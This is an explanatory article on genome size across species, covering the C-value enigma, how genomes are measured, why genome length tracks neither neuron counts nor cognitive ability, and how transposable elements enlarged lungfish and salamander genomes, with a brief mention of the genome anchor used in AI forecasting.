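# Genome size across species, the C-value enigma, and what genome length says about cognitive capacity

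## What genome length measures and why it puzzled biologists

Genome size is the amount of DNA in one complete set of an organism's chromosomes. Among animals it varies at least 7,000-fold, and the variation does not match how complicated an animal looks or how much it can learn. Some salamanders have about 40 times as much DNA in each cell as humans, and lungfish and onions also have much more than humans. Biologists call the questions this raises the C-value enigma. These questions matter for any attempt to use genome length to measure how much information it takes to build an animal or a mind.

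### DNA, chromosomes and the C-value

DNA is a long molecule of two strands wound round each other. Each strand is a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, the bases adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) and cytosine (C). An A on one strand always faces a T on the other, and a G always faces a C, so the order of bases on one strand fixes the order on the other. Two facing bases form a base pair, the unit biologists use to measure the length of DNA. A million base pairs make 1 Mb and a billion make 1 Gb, where the b stands for base pairs, not bits or bytes.

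A chromosome is one very long DNA molecule and the proteins that package it. A human egg or sperm is haploid, meaning it has a single set of 23 chromosomes. Most body cells are diploid, meaning they have two sets, one from each parent. A gene is a stretch of DNA from which the cell makes a working product, usually a protein. Coding DNA is the part that the cell translates into protein. The rest is non-coding, including long stretches inside genes that the cell cuts out of its working copy before it makes the protein.

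The C-value of a species is the amount of DNA in one haploid nucleus before the cell copies that DNA. Hewson Swift introduced the notation in 1950 without explaining the letter, and later writers guessed that it stood for "class", "content" or "complement". *The Origin, Evolution and Proposed Stabilization of the Terms ‘Genome Size’* (Greilhuber, Doležel and colleagues, 2005) quotes Swift's 1975 explanation that the C "stood for nothing more glamorous than constant". Researchers give C-values in picograms (trillionths of a gram) or in base pairs, and one picogram of DNA contains about 978 million base pairs. The human C-value is about 3.1 picograms, or 3 billion base pairs (3 Gb).

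Polyploid species, which have more than two sets of chromosomes, complicate this. A body cell of bread wheat has 42 chromosomes, in three different ancestral sets with two copies of each. A wheat egg cell therefore has 21 chromosomes in three sets, and wheat's C-value includes the DNA of all three. Botanists have not always calculated C-values the same way. Greilhuber and colleagues report that one team working on bananas with three chromosome sets divided the DNA of a body cell by three, while another divided it by two, and both called the result a C-value. They propose always dividing by two. The problem does not arise in most animals, but it matters when a plant ranks near the top of a list of genome sizes, because a plant that doubles its chromosomes doubles its C-value without gaining any new kinds of genes.

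### Measuring a genome

Older laboratory methods estimate the amount of DNA without sequencing it. In densitometry, a technician stains nuclei using the Feulgen reaction, which dates from the 1920s and colours DNA selectively, then measures how much light each nucleus absorbs. A nucleus with more DNA takes up more stain and absorbs more light.

Flow cytometry works on the same principle but measures nuclei in a stream. In *Genetic Architecture of Local Adaptation in Lunar and Diurnal Emergence Times*, a study of a marine midge, the researchers broke up tissue, stained the nuclei with an ultraviolet dye and ran them one by one through a capillary past a detector. The signal is proportional to the amount of DNA in the nucleus, but it gives only a ratio, so the team needed species of known genome size for comparison. The midge genome came out at 0.1 picograms when compared with one fruit fly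 and 0.14 when compared with another, a 40 percent difference caused by the choice of standard.

Stains can also cause errors. *The C-value Enigma in Plants and Animals* (Gregory, 2005) describes how sunflowers once seemed to change their DNA content with the light they received, because light led them to make compounds that interfere with the dye. Such errors matter a lot when comparing two populations of sunflowers, but they could not produce a difference of several thousandfold.

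The third method is to sequence the genome and count the letters. A sequencing machine reads DNA in fragments, and software joins the fragments where their ends overlap. This works well where the sequence is unique. Where the same sequence recurs many times, a fragment from one copy fits equally well against any other, so the software may merge the copies or leave a gap, which makes the assembly too short.

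How much of a genome an assembly misses depends on the species. *High-Quality Genome Assemblies Reveal Evolutionary Dynamics of Repetitive DNA and Structural Rearrangements* reports assemblies of 189 to 316 Mb for three fruit-fly species of the *Drosophila virilis* group, compared with about 400 Mb for *D. virilis* by flow cytometry. Most of the missing DNA is a seven-base-pair sequence repeated in very long runs. *The Genome of Apera spica-venti* reports 4.62 Gb for a weedy grass by flow cytometry and 4.06 Gb for its main assembly, a shortfall of 12 percent. *The genome sequence of dewberry, Rubus caesius L.* reports a shortfall of about 22 percent for the dewberry, a relative of the blackberry.

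Assemblies tend to underestimate very large genomes the most because those genomes consist mostly of repeats. *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size*, a comparison across many animals, found that assemblies fell further short for larger genomes, although its better assemblies still came close to the true sizes. The tendency has exceptions. The dewberry has less than a fifth of the grass's DNA, but its assembly missed a larger share of the genome. Biologists normally prefer densitometry or flow cytometry for comparisons between species.

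### From base pairs to bytes

Genome length can be converted into computer storage. Each position along one strand holds one of four letters, and two yes-or-no choices are enough to specify which, so each base pair takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The human haploid set of 3 billion base pairs therefore takes 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes at 8 bits to the byte. A body cell has two sets and so takes twice as much storage, but the second set is very nearly a copy of the first.

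A base pair can carry at most two bits of information, and only if all four letters are equally common. In human DNA, G and C together make up only about 41 percent of the letters, which lowers the figure slightly, to about 1.98 bits. Repetition lowers it much more. If the seven-letter unit in the fruit flies occurred a million times in a row, the run would count for 14 million bits by length, but describing it would take only 14 bits for the unit and about 20 more for the number of copies.

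The figure also does not depend on whether the sequence does anything. A random shuffle of the human genome's letters would still take up 750 megabytes, though no organism could grow from it. Raw genomic bits, meaning genome length times two, measure total storage and do not show how much of it holds instructions.

### From constancy to paradox

Biologists in the 1940s had a good reason to think that the amount of DNA reflected the amount of genetic instructions. They were still working out whether genes consisted of DNA or protein. In 1948 Vendrely and Vendrely isolated nuclei from the tissues of a few mammals, chiefly calf, ox and bull, and measured the DNA in each nucleus. Within a species, every body tissue gave the same amount, and sperm gave half of it. The protein in chromosomes varied widely from one type of cell to another. Hereditary material should follow the pattern seen in DNA,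 since each parent contributes one set, and the Vendrelys took their result as a strong argument that genes consisted of DNA. Swift soon found the same constancy of DNA in frogs, mice, grasshoppers and two plants.

The measurements within species supported the claim that genes consist of DNA, but they did not rule out DNA that isn't part of any gene. Still, they made it easy to assume that species with more DNA have more genes, and that more complex animals need more genes and therefore have more DNA.

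Surveys across species, which began around 1950, produced evidence against the idea. The amount of DNA per cell fell from lungfish and amphibians to reptiles and birds, when it should have risen. In 1969 the biologists Jack King and Thomas Jukes listed examples, which Sandwalk's *Non-Darwinian Evolution in 1969* (2013), a post on a biochemistry blog, quotes at length. A bullfrog cell had two and a half times as much DNA as a human cell, and a lungfish cell had 17 times as much. The lungfish also had almost 60 times as much as the gar pike, another fish. King and Jukes thought it hardly likely that such differences reflected differences in the number of working genes.

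The molecular biologist C. A. Thomas named the problem the C-value paradox in 1971. *C-value paradox* (Lakhotia, 2023) quotes his remark that differences in DNA content between species were "harmless information" until it emerged that some amphibians and fish had more than 20 times as much DNA as people. Thomas also objected that related species with similar bodies could differ tenfold or more, and that even the smallest genomes in a group seemed to hold far more DNA than their genes required.

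Biologists soon ruled out two possible explanations for the mismatch between genome size and complexity. One was that the measurements were wrong, and the other was that salamander chromosomes contained many parallel strands, so that the same sequence was counted many times. Some individual figures, including the record, have since fallen, but the mismatch remains. *The Modulation of DNA Content* (1999) repeats a textbook claim that *Amoeba dubia* has 200 times as much DNA as a human, which later biologists have come to doubt. *Recent updates and developments to plant genome size databases* gives the largest reliable estimate of its time as 149 Gb, about 50 times the human figure, for the flowering plant *Paris japonica*.

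Another proposal was that the extra DNA served as a reserve for future evolution. Thomas replied that "selection is applied to the organism as it is, not as it might be". A salamander gains nothing today from DNA that its descendants might use in a million years.

### From paradox to enigma

The contradiction went away once biologists understood that most DNA in most large genomes does not code for protein. In the 1960s they found that plant and animal genomes contain large amounts of repetitive sequence, and that the amount differs widely between species. A genome could therefore be long without having many genes. Thomas calculated that if 98 percent of a fly's DNA is irrelevant to its genes, about 99.98 percent of the DNA of the newt *Triturus* must be too. This follows if both animals need about the same amount of gene sequence and the newt's genome is 100 times as long, since 2 percent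 of the fly's genome would then equal 0.02 percent of the newt's.

Sequencing has since shown that species with similar numbers of genes can have genomes of very different sizes. According to the review *Selfish genetic elements*, thale cress and the Norway spruce each have around 30,000 genes, but the spruce genome is about 100 times larger because transposable elements (sequences that can copy or move themselves around the genome) have accumulated in it. Genes also vary in length without any change in what they code for. According to *The Modulation of DNA Content*, a gene with 1,000 base pairs of coding sequence takes up about 1,100 base pairs in the single-celled *Paramecium* and 3,600 in a vertebrate.

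That explained why DNA content and gene number come apart. It did not explain why a lungfish has so much non-coding DNA and a pufferfish so little. Gregory objected that the word "paradox" leads people to look for one solution and to announce it as the answer, when several different things need explaining. In 2001 he proposed "C-value enigma" for the whole set of questions:

- Where does non-coding DNA come from?
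- How do genomes gain it and lose it?
- Does it affect the organism, or even do something useful for it?
- How does its distribution differ between groups of organisms?
- Why do some species have so much of it and others so little?

Not everyone thinks the new name is needed. *The C-value Paradox*, a blog post from What's in Your Genome?, says that even "enigma" is dropping out of use, since biologists now have good models of how junk DNA, whose sequence makes no difference to the organism, builds up. Lakhotia also calls the paradox redundant, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks that much non-coding DNA does useful work, and that the puzzle arose from expecting evolution to be as economical as an engineer. But he accepts that regulatory work cannot account for species with many times more DNA than relatives of similar complexity, and he attributes those cases to accidents that persisted.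 Although they disagree about what non-coding DNA is for, neither thinks that genome length shows how many genes a species has.

AI forecasters are interested in genome size because some of them have treated it as a measure of the information needed to produce intelligence. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra included a "genome anchor" among her hypotheses. It holds that an AI model capable of transforming the economy would need about as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as the human genome has bytes, which is the 750 million calculated above.

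## Genome length set against cognitive capacity across species

Ranking animals by genome length does not rank them even roughly by what they can learn, so genome length is not a measure of the information needed to build a mind. The axolotl, a salamander, has about ten times as much DNA in a set of chromosomes as a human, while a raven, which matches chimpanzees on many tests, has less than half as much as a human. A few odd species would not rule out a correlation, however, and genome length is loosely related to neuron number, though the reason is not obvious.

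### Comparing minds

Behavioural tests give direct evidence of cognitive capacity, but their results are hard to compare across species. A test that requires hands is unfair to a bird, and an animal may fail because it is frightened or not hungry. Biologists therefore also count neurons, the cells that process signals in the brain. They usually break brain tissue down into a suspension of loose nuclei, count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, and use an antibody to identify those that came from neurons.

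In *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) counted brain neurons in 107 reptile species and 37 bird species, and added earlier counts to reach 251 species. Birds and mammals have on average about 20 times as many neurons as expected for a reptile of the same body weight. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million brain neurons, half as many as a goldcrest, a 4.5-gram songbird.

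Neuron counts are a better guide to cognitive capacity than brain size, because two brains of the same size can hold very different numbers of neurons. Among birds, they also correlate with behaviour to some extent. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which species with more neurons in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, were more innovative. But *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that the correlation with performance is too noisy to infer an animal's behaviour from its neuron count, especially between distantly related groups. So a thousandfold gap in neurons probably reflects some difference in cognition, but a 20 percent gap between distantly related animals may not.

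### Seventeen genomes

In the table, raw storage is genome length at two bits per base pair. *The inbred newt genome unveils molecular mechanisms of behavior, development, and regeneration* (Kimura, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) gives the lengths for the axolotl and three sequenced lungfishes. The onion's length comes from *The Case for Junk DNA* (Palazzo and Gregory, 2014), and the length for *Paris japonica* comes from *Is There an Upper Limit to Genome Size?* (Hidalgo, Pellicer and colleagues, 2017). *A 160 Gbp fork fern genome shatters size record for eukaryotes* (Fernández, Amice and colleagues, 2024) reports the measurement for the fern that holds the record. The remaining lengths are rounded standard values. A dash means no dependable count exists for the whole brain.

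| Species | Genome length (Gb) | Raw storage (megabytes) | Neurons | A tested ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 | 750 | 86 billion | Language |
| Chimpanzee | 3 | 750 | about 28 billion, estimated from brain mass | Using tools, judging causes |
| Mouse | 2.7 | 675 | 71 million | Learning mazes |
| Raven | 1.2 | 300 | 2.2 billion | Judging quantities and causes |
| Chicken | 1.2 | 300 | 220 million | Telling small numbers apart |
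| Pufferfish | 0.4 | 100 | – | Little tested |
| Octopus | 2.7 | 675 | 500 million, most of them in the arms | Telling shapes apart |
| Honeybee | 0.25 | 63 | 960,000 | Learning "same" and "different" |
| *C. elegans* (a roundworm) | 0.1 | 25 | 302 | Learning to avoid harmful bacteria |
| Axolotl | 32 | 8,000 | – | Learning simple associations |
| Australian lungfish | 37 | 9,250 | – | Little tested |
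| African lungfish | 40 | 10,000 | – | Little tested |
| South American lungfish | 91 | 22,750 | – | Little tested |
| Marbled lungfish | 120–130 | 30,000–32,500 | – | Little tested |
| Onion | 16 | 4,000 | none | – |
| *Paris japonica* (a flowering plant) | 148.8 | 37,200 | none | – |
| Fork fern (*Tmesipteris oblanceolata*) | 160.5 | 40,100 | none | – |

The largest lungfish genomes have the least certain lengths. For the marbled lungfish, Hidalgo and colleagues list 130 Gb from staining, while *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size* gives 120 Gb. Researchers measured the South American lungfish genome at 121 Gb by staining nuclei, but sequencing gave 91 Gb, a quarter less. Both methods can err, so the true length could lie anywhere between the two. Even the lowest of these estimates is far longer than the human genome.

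The doubtful record for the single-celled *Amoeba dubia* is 670 Gb in older lists and 685 Gb in Hidalgo and colleagues. They explain that the original measurement used chemical analysis of whole cells instead of isolated nuclei, so it would have included DNA from mitochondria (the cell's energy-producing structures) and from whatever the amoeba had recently eaten. Another researcher who questioned the result got values about ten times smaller for *Amoeba*. The way single-celled organisms are prepared can also change the result greatly. For one species of plankton, living samples gave 11 Gb and chemically preserved ones gave 232 Gb. Even a tenth of the old amoeba figure would be more than 20 times the size of the human genome.

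### Salamanders and lungfishes

*Hellbender Genome Sequences Shed Light on Genomic Expansion* (Sun and Mueller, 2014) gives a range of 14 to 120 Gb for salamander genomes. The Iberian ribbed newt has 20 Gb, the hellbender (a large North American river salamander) about 55, and the Neuse River waterdog 118. If the extra DNA encoded a better brain, the waterdog should have much greater cognitive capacity than the newt.

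There is no sign that salamanders' large genomes give them greater cognitive capacity, although the behavioural evidence is thin because psychologists have tested few salamanders. The anatomical evidence is better, and it goes against the idea that more DNA makes a more capable brain. Kverková and colleagues note that newts and salamanders have reduced brain sizes. Sun and Mueller report that salamanders with larger genomes tend to have simpler brains, which biologists attribute to larger cells and slower cell division.

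Neuron counts for amphibians are scarce. What We Owe the Future's *Vertebrate neuron counts* (2023), a set of estimates compiled for a book on the ethics of the long-term future, includes only one amphibian total, an old count of 9.8 million for a European frog. Kaplan, Öztürk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neotenic and Metamorphic Axolotl Brain Complexity*, counted cells in the forebrains of young axolotls. They found about 147,000 in animals that had kept their larval form and 171,000 in those that had become land-living adults after hormone treatment. The paper labels these cells as neurons in the text but as total cells in the table, and the counts leave out the rest of the brain. They still suggest that an axolotl has far fewer neurons than a mouse, despite having about 12 times as much DNA.

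In an even closer comparison, the marbled lungfish (*Protopterus aethiopicus*) has about three times as much DNA as the African lungfish (*Protopterus annectens*), which belongs to the same genus. The two figures come from different methods, but a gap like the one between methods for the South American lungfish would explain only a small part of the difference.

### Mouse, chimpanzee and human

Humans, chimpanzees and mice have genomes of nearly the same length but very different brains. A human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, with a genome only about 11 percent longer. Humans also have roughly three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, though their genomes barely differ in length. Palazzo and Gregory point out that the human genome is average in size for a mammal.

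The apparent cognitive difference between humans and chimpanzees depends on the test. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, describe an earlier experiment that gave the same tasks to two-and-a-half-year-old children and to chimpanzees with an average age of ten. The two groups did about equally well on problems about the physical world, such as quantity and cause, but the children did much better on social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. The cognitive difference is far larger between adult humans and chimpanzees, even though human genome length doesn't change with age.

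Genes can still help explain the difference between a mouse and a human. Two genomes of the same length can contain different sequences, and a small change in a developmental instruction can have a large effect. If every cell in a growing brain divided once more, the number of neurons would double, and ten extra doublings would be nearly enough to get from a mouse's total to a human's. Real brains do not grow so uniformly, but the example shows how the number of neurons could rise a thousandfold with almost no DNA added to the genome.

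### Ravens, parrots and honeybees

Birds have short genomes for land vertebrates, yet some perform as well as apes on cognitive tests. Pika and colleagues adapted a set of tasks used on children and chimpanzees so that birds could answer with their beaks, then tested eight hand-raised ravens at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months. The ravens had their full abilities by four months. They scored much like adult chimpanzees and orangutans on tasks about quantity, causality, social learning, communication and reading others' intentions.

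The sample was small, one bird dropped out, and the experimenters had raised the birds themselves. Some tasks also test less than their labels suggest. The "theory of mind" tasks, for instance, included following a person's gaze, which an animal can do without any idea of what the person is thinking.

A simpler task gives a similar result. The experimenter puts food inside a transparent tube, and the animal has to reach it through the open end instead of pecking or grabbing at the wall. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, ravens succeeded every time, as chimpanzees do, though their brains are about 26 times smaller. Jackdaws did better than bonobos and gorillas. Gutiérrez-Ibáñez, Iwaniuk and Wylie (2018) list tool-making, vocal learning and self-recognition in mirrors among parrots' wide range of abilities in *Parrots have evolved a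 primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, and say that only corvids (the crow family) and primates match the whole set.

These skills may be specialised. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* notes that researchers have often tested each corvid species on something it already does in the wild, such as hiding food or using tools, and that success on such tasks may not show a general ability to solve new problems. The ravens' results across many kinds of task partly answer this objection. Even specialised skills need a brain that can produce them, and a genome of 1.2 Gb is enough for such a brain.

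A short genome does not imply high cognitive capacity. Chickens have about as much DNA as ravens but a tenth as many neurons. *Cellular Scaling Rules for Brains of the Galliform Birds (Aves, Galliformes)* reports that galliforms, the group that includes chickens, have about half as many neurons as parrots and songbirds with brains of the same mass. It also describes galliform cognition as comparable in many respects to that of non-primate mammals, so chickens are not obviously less capable than mice, which have more than twice as much DNA.

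Honeybees can learn to choose whichever of two colours matches one they have just seen, then apply the same rule to patterns they have not seen before. They do this with fewer than a million neurons and a genome less than a hundredth the length of the axolotl's. Bees are difficult to compare with salamanders because researchers have tested bees far more thoroughly, but the bees' performance alone shows that learning an abstract rule does not require a long genome.

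### Testing for a correlation

A proper test begins by taking logarithms of both quantities. On a linear axis long enough to include the marbled lungfish, at 130 Gb, every animal from the roundworm to the human would fall within the first 2 or 3 percent of the scale. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 0.1 and 1 Gb are as far apart as 10 and 100 Gb.

For the eight animals in the table with a neuron total, the correlation between the logarithm of genome length and the logarithm of neuron number is 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. This is weaker support for genome length as a measure of brains than it appears, because the correlation comes largely from two animals, the roundworm and the honeybee, which have short genomes and few neurons. Without them it falls below 0.4, which means very little with six species.

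The correlation also depends on which animals have had their neurons counted. Kverková and colleagues knew of neuron counts for only two species of amphibian and two miniature species of ray-finned fish, so salamanders and lungfishes, which have the longest animal genomes, hardly appear in the data. If the axolotl were added to the original eight animals and assumed to have as many neurons as the frog, which is probably an overestimate, the correlation would drop from 0.91 to 0.57.

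A larger sample would not be enough to fix this, because related species are not independent data points. Palazzo and Gregory note that biologists have measured more than 200 salamander genomes, and that every one is at least four times as long as the human genome. This is good evidence that long genomes are not freakish exceptions, but the genomes should not be counted as 200 separate pieces of evidence in a correlation. Sun and Mueller compared the hellbender with lungless salamanders, whose lineage separated from the hellbender's at the earliest split among living salamanders. Both groups have many transposable elements of the same class, and both lose DNA slowly. The likeliest explanation is that the common ancestor of all living salamanders already had these features and an expanded genome. In that case, most of the 200 data points would reflect the same expansion.

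The biologist Joseph Felsenstein worked out the standard correction in 1985. Instead of comparing species, it compares the changes that occurred since they separated. Take two closely related species whose values for some trait, such as log genome length, are x₁ and x₂, at the ends of branches of the family tree with lengths v₁ and v₂. Their contrast is

(x₁ − x₂) / √(v₁ + v₂)

The division allows for the fact that species which separated long ago have had more time to drift apart. The method then replaces the pair with an estimate of their common ancestor's value,

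(x₁/v₁ + x₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

and adds v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂) to the ancestor's own branch, because that value is only an estimate. It repeats the calculation down to the root of the tree. A tree of 100 species with simple two-way splits yields 99 contrasts for each trait, and the researcher tests whether large contrasts in one trait go with large contrasts in the other.

Humans and chimpanzees, for example, separated about 6 million years ago, so each branch has length 6. The logarithms of their neuron numbers differ by 0.49, which gives a contrast of 0.49/√12, or about 0.14. Their contrast in genome length is close to zero, so neuron number changed while genome length hardly did.

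Many researchers now use a related method, phylogenetic regression, which fits a line to the original species values but expects close relatives to deviate from it in similar ways. A number between 0 and 1, written λ, describes how strongly relatives resemble one another in these deviations. When Kverková and colleagues compared relative brain size with relative neuron density across their 251 species, λ was 0.92, so ignoring ancestry would have been a serious error. The two traits rose together in birds and in reptiles but showed no significant relationship in mammals as a whole.

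Correcting for shared ancestry can change a result considerably. *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size* related genome size to the amount of DNA in transposable elements across 672 animal species. An ordinary regression on log scales accounted for 75 percent of the variation in genome size. With Felsenstein's contrasts, the share fell to 42 percent, and within birds alone to 4 percent. The overall relationship held after the correction, but much less evidence supports a link between genome length and neuron number. A convincing test of that link would need neuron counts from many salamanders, lungfishes and other fishes.

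### The rising minimum

The correlation across the eight animals does reflect a real pattern, in which the smallest genome found in a group tends to be larger in groups with more elaborate bodies. The bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* has a genome of about 0.58 Mb. Hidalgo and colleagues report that the smallest known genome among eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, is 2.3 Mb, in a single-celled parasite called a microsporidian. The smallest known animal genome, in a roundworm that attacks plant roots, is about 20 Mb. The smallest vertebrate genomes, those of pufferfishes, are close to 400 Mb.

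Minimum genome size rises roughly 700-fold from the bacterium to the pufferfish. But genome size varies at least 7,000-fold among animals alone, and about 350-fold among vertebrates. Genomes vary so much in size above the minimum that an animal's genome length is a very poor guide to its minimum.

Genome size has a minimum because an organism that loses too much working sequence dies. There is no equally firm limit on extra DNA. In 2017 Hidalgo and colleagues suggested that genomes might not be able to grow much beyond 150 Gb, partly because of the energy and nutrients needed to copy and repair so much DNA. The fork fern's genome, measured since then, is about 10 Gb larger than that.

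Minimum genome size is also an imperfect guide to complexity. Three of the four smallest genomes above belong to parasites, which can lose genes for things their hosts provide. The groups also overlap, since the largest bacterial genomes, at about 15 Mb, are several times longer than the microsporidian's. Among land vertebrates, the minimum does not follow cognition at all. The shortest salamander genome, at 14 Gb, is longer than any bird's or mammal's.

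### What plants can show

Plants are not evidence for or against a correlation between genome length and cognition. They have no neurons, so they cannot be plotted on a logarithmic scale of neuron count. Giving them a low intelligence score would confuse the question of what makes one brain better than another with that of why some organisms have brains.

Many of the plants with the longest genomes have them partly because they carry extra sets of chromosomes. *Paris japonica* has eight sets in a body cell, so its C-value covers four sets of about 37 Gb each. The fork fern *Tmesipteris obliqua*, a close relative of the record holder, has a C-value of 147 Gb and also has about 37 Gb per set. That is 12 times the human figure and about the same as the Australian lungfish. According to Hidalgo and colleagues, every plant known in 2017 to exceed 100 Gb had extra sets, with the possible exception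 of mistletoe. The giant genomes of salamanders and lungfishes grew through the slow build-up of non-coding DNA, without any recent doubling of chromosome sets.

The onion is a cleaner case because it has the usual two sets of chromosomes. Palazzo and Gregory challenge anyone who thinks that most DNA does something for the organism to explain why an onion needs five times as much as a human. The same challenge applies within the onion's genus, where genome length varies more than fourfold without extra sets of chromosomes. For cognition, plants show only that a genome can grow to 50 times human length in an organism without a brain, so a long genome in an animal is not in itself evidence of more instructions for its brain.

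## How genomes grow and shrink, and why lineages differ

Animal genomes grow mainly when transposable elements, DNA sequences that can copy or move themselves, add new copies faster than the genome loses old DNA. Biologists largely agree that this is how lungfishes and salamanders came to have such long genomes, but they disagree about why the growth went so far in some lineages and not in others. The best-known explanation, that natural selection in small populations is too weak to remove slightly harmful DNA, has found little support in recent tests on large numbers of species.

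### Copying and moving

Most of the extra DNA in giant animal genomes comes from retrotransposons, which copy themselves through RNA. The cell transcribes a retrotransposon into RNA, a working copy of the DNA, as it would a gene, and uses part of that RNA to make proteins. One of these is reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that builds DNA from an RNA template. The new DNA goes into a chromosome at a different place while the original stays where it was, so every successful round makes the genome longer.

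Retrotransposons differ in how they copy themselves into the chromosome. LTR elements have the same sequence, a "long terminal repeat", at both ends, and their DNA copy is complete before it enters the chromosome. LINEs, or long interspersed nuclear elements, code for an enzyme that cuts the chromosome and then builds the copy at the cut. The copying often stops partway and leaves a fragment that can never move again. SINEs are much shorter, code for no proteins and rely on the enzymes from LINEs.

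DNA transposons move without first being copied into RNA. An enzyme called transposase cuts the element out of the chromosome and pastes it in somewhere else, which by itself doesn't lengthen the genome. But the number of copies can rise if the element moves while the cell is copying its DNA. The cell may repair the gap using the other new copy of the chromosome, which still contains the element, and so end up with the element in both the old place and the new one.

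A new insertion lengthens the genome of a whole species only if it arises in a cell that leads to eggs or sperm and then spreads over generations until every member carries it. Geneticists call this spread fixation.

### Longer introns and doubled genomes

Elements often land in introns, the stretches of a gene that the cell cuts out of the RNA copy before making a protein. An insertion there usually leaves the protein unchanged, so introns can grow very long. In *Giant lungfish genome elucidates the conquest of land by vertebrates*, Meyer, Schloissnig and colleagues (2021) found an average intron length of about 50,000 base pairs in the Australian lungfish, against 6,000 in humans and 1,000 in a pufferfish. The longest lungfish intron is 5.8 million base pairs, ten times as long as the genome of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*. Yet introns take up about 21 percent of the genome in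 both lungfish and humans, so the DNA inside genes and the DNA between them seem to have grown in proportion.

Genomes also grow through whole-genome duplication, in which an error in cell division gives the offspring a second copy of every chromosome. This doubles the genes along with the rest of the DNA. Transposable elements, by contrast, lengthen a genome but leave the number of genes almost unchanged. Over millions of years, most of the spare gene copies from a duplication decay or disappear.

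Biologists can therefore tell the two apart by looking at genes that normally occur only once. *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size* did this with a standard set of 954 such genes. The share that was duplicated accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in animal genome size. More than 30 percent of the genes were duplicated in 24 species. Thirteen of those species were sturgeons, salmon or carp and their relatives, all from groups with known duplications.

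Whole-genome duplication and the spread of transposable elements can also occur together. Rubio, Neddermeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Anuran genome size evolution is driven by relatively recent retrotransposon activity*, cite the Atlantic salmon, in which a burst of transposable elements followed a whole-genome duplication. They note that such duplications are common in plants and very uncommon in amphibians.

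### How cells silence elements

Cells have several defences against transposable elements. *Investigation of the activity of transposable elements* (Carducci, Carotti and colleagues, 2021) describes one that works in the cells that produce eggs and sperm. Some regions of the genome, called piRNA clusters, contain remnants of elements that inserted themselves there. The cell transcribes a cluster into one long RNA and cuts that RNA into pieces about 23 to 31 letters long, called piRNAs. Each piRNA attaches to a PIWI protein and can pair with matching RNA from other copies of the same element. The protein then destroys the matching RNA or helps shut down the DNA that produced it.

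Another defence uses KRAB zinc finger proteins. One end of the protein binds to a particular sequence within an element, and the other attracts proteins that pack the surrounding DNA too tightly for the cell to transcribe. Both defences depend on recognising a sequence, so they can fail against an element that is new to the genome or has mutated.

### Losing DNA

Silencing stops an element from making new copies, but the old ones remain until they are deleted. When a cell copies or repairs its DNA, it sometimes skips a few letters, and these small losses add up over millions of years. Recombination, the exchange of DNA between matching stretches of chromosome, can remove much longer pieces. If two nearby copies of an element pair by mistake, the exchange can cut out one copy and everything between the two. An LTR element can lose most of its length this way because its two ends match.

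Sun and Mueller estimated how fast salamanders lose DNA through small deletions. They compared 31,920 copies of LINE-type elements in the hellbender, each with a reconstruction of the sequence it came from. For each copy, they counted the letters lost, subtracted the letters gained and divided by the number of single-letter changes, a rough measure of elapsed time. The hellbender and four lungless salamanders lost DNA more slowly than five vertebrates with genomes of ordinary size, including humans and chickens. The method counts only gains and losses of up to 30 letters, so it misses large deletions.

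A simple equation shows how gain and loss combine. If a genome of length G gains g million base pairs every million years and loses a fraction d of its length, then

change in length per million years = g − dG

An imaginary genome of 3,000 Mb stays the same length if, every million years, it gains 6 Mb and loses 0.2 percent of its length, also 6 Mb. If the loss rate halves, the genome grows toward 6,000 Mb, where gains and losses balance again, but after 100 million years it has reached only about 3,300 Mb. If insertion speeds up tenfold instead, the genome reaches about 7,900 Mb in the same time. Slow deletion can explain why a genome stays large, but a genome needs rapid insertion to grow quickly.

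### The lungfishes

Lungfish genomes have grown very fast. Meyer and colleagues first identified 67 percent of the Australian lungfish genome as repetitive. They then masked those parts and searched again, which raised the total to about 90 percent. LINEs, a type of retrotransposon, are the most abundant elements. *African lungfish genome sheds light on the vertebrate water-to-land transition* (2021) likewise attributes the size of the African species' genome mainly to retrotransposons.

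*The genomes of all lungfish inform on genome expansion and tetrapod evolution* (Schartl, Woltering and colleagues, 2024) added the genome of the South American lungfish, which is about 30 times as long as the human genome. Eighteen of its 19 chromosomes are each longer than the entire human genome. Yet Schartl and colleagues found only 19,777 protein-coding genes in it, roughly as many as humans have. The African lungfish has 19,181. The 2021 analysis had listed 31,120 genes for the Australian lungfish, but Schartl and colleagues counted 21,552 with a better method. The earlier method had probably counted fragments of some genes separately. Meyer and colleagues had already ruled out a recent whole-genome duplication, because the chromosomes still closely match those of other vertebrates.

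Both studies estimated how fast the genomes grew by reconstructing the sizes of ancestral genomes from living species. The 2021 study put early growth at about 160 Mb per million years, slowing to about 39 Mb in the Australian lineage over the last 200 million years. The 2024 study estimated 124 Mb per million years for the early period, 152 Mb for the shared ancestors of the African and South American species, and 371 Mb for the South American lineage since it split from the African one about 100 million years ago. The gap between the two early figures shows how rough these reconstructions are. They also assume steady growth between branching points, so they would miss a short burst.

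Even the fastest of these rates, 371 base pairs a year, requires little change in any one generation. A complete human LINE is about 6,000 base pairs long, so one such insertion reaching fixation every 16 years would be enough.

Fossils give some independent evidence that lungfish genomes expanded after the group first appeared. Fossil bone preserves small cavities that once held living cells, and cell size correlates closely with genome size. Measurements of these cavities suggest that early lungfishes had small cells, and therefore small genomes.

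Transposable elements are still moving in lungfishes. Schartl and colleagues compared the genomes of two African lungfish, looking for nearly perfect copies of one LINE family. They found 27 in one animal and could locate the matching position in the other for 13 of them. The second animal had no insertion at six of those positions. Since the two belong to the same species, those six insertions must be recent.

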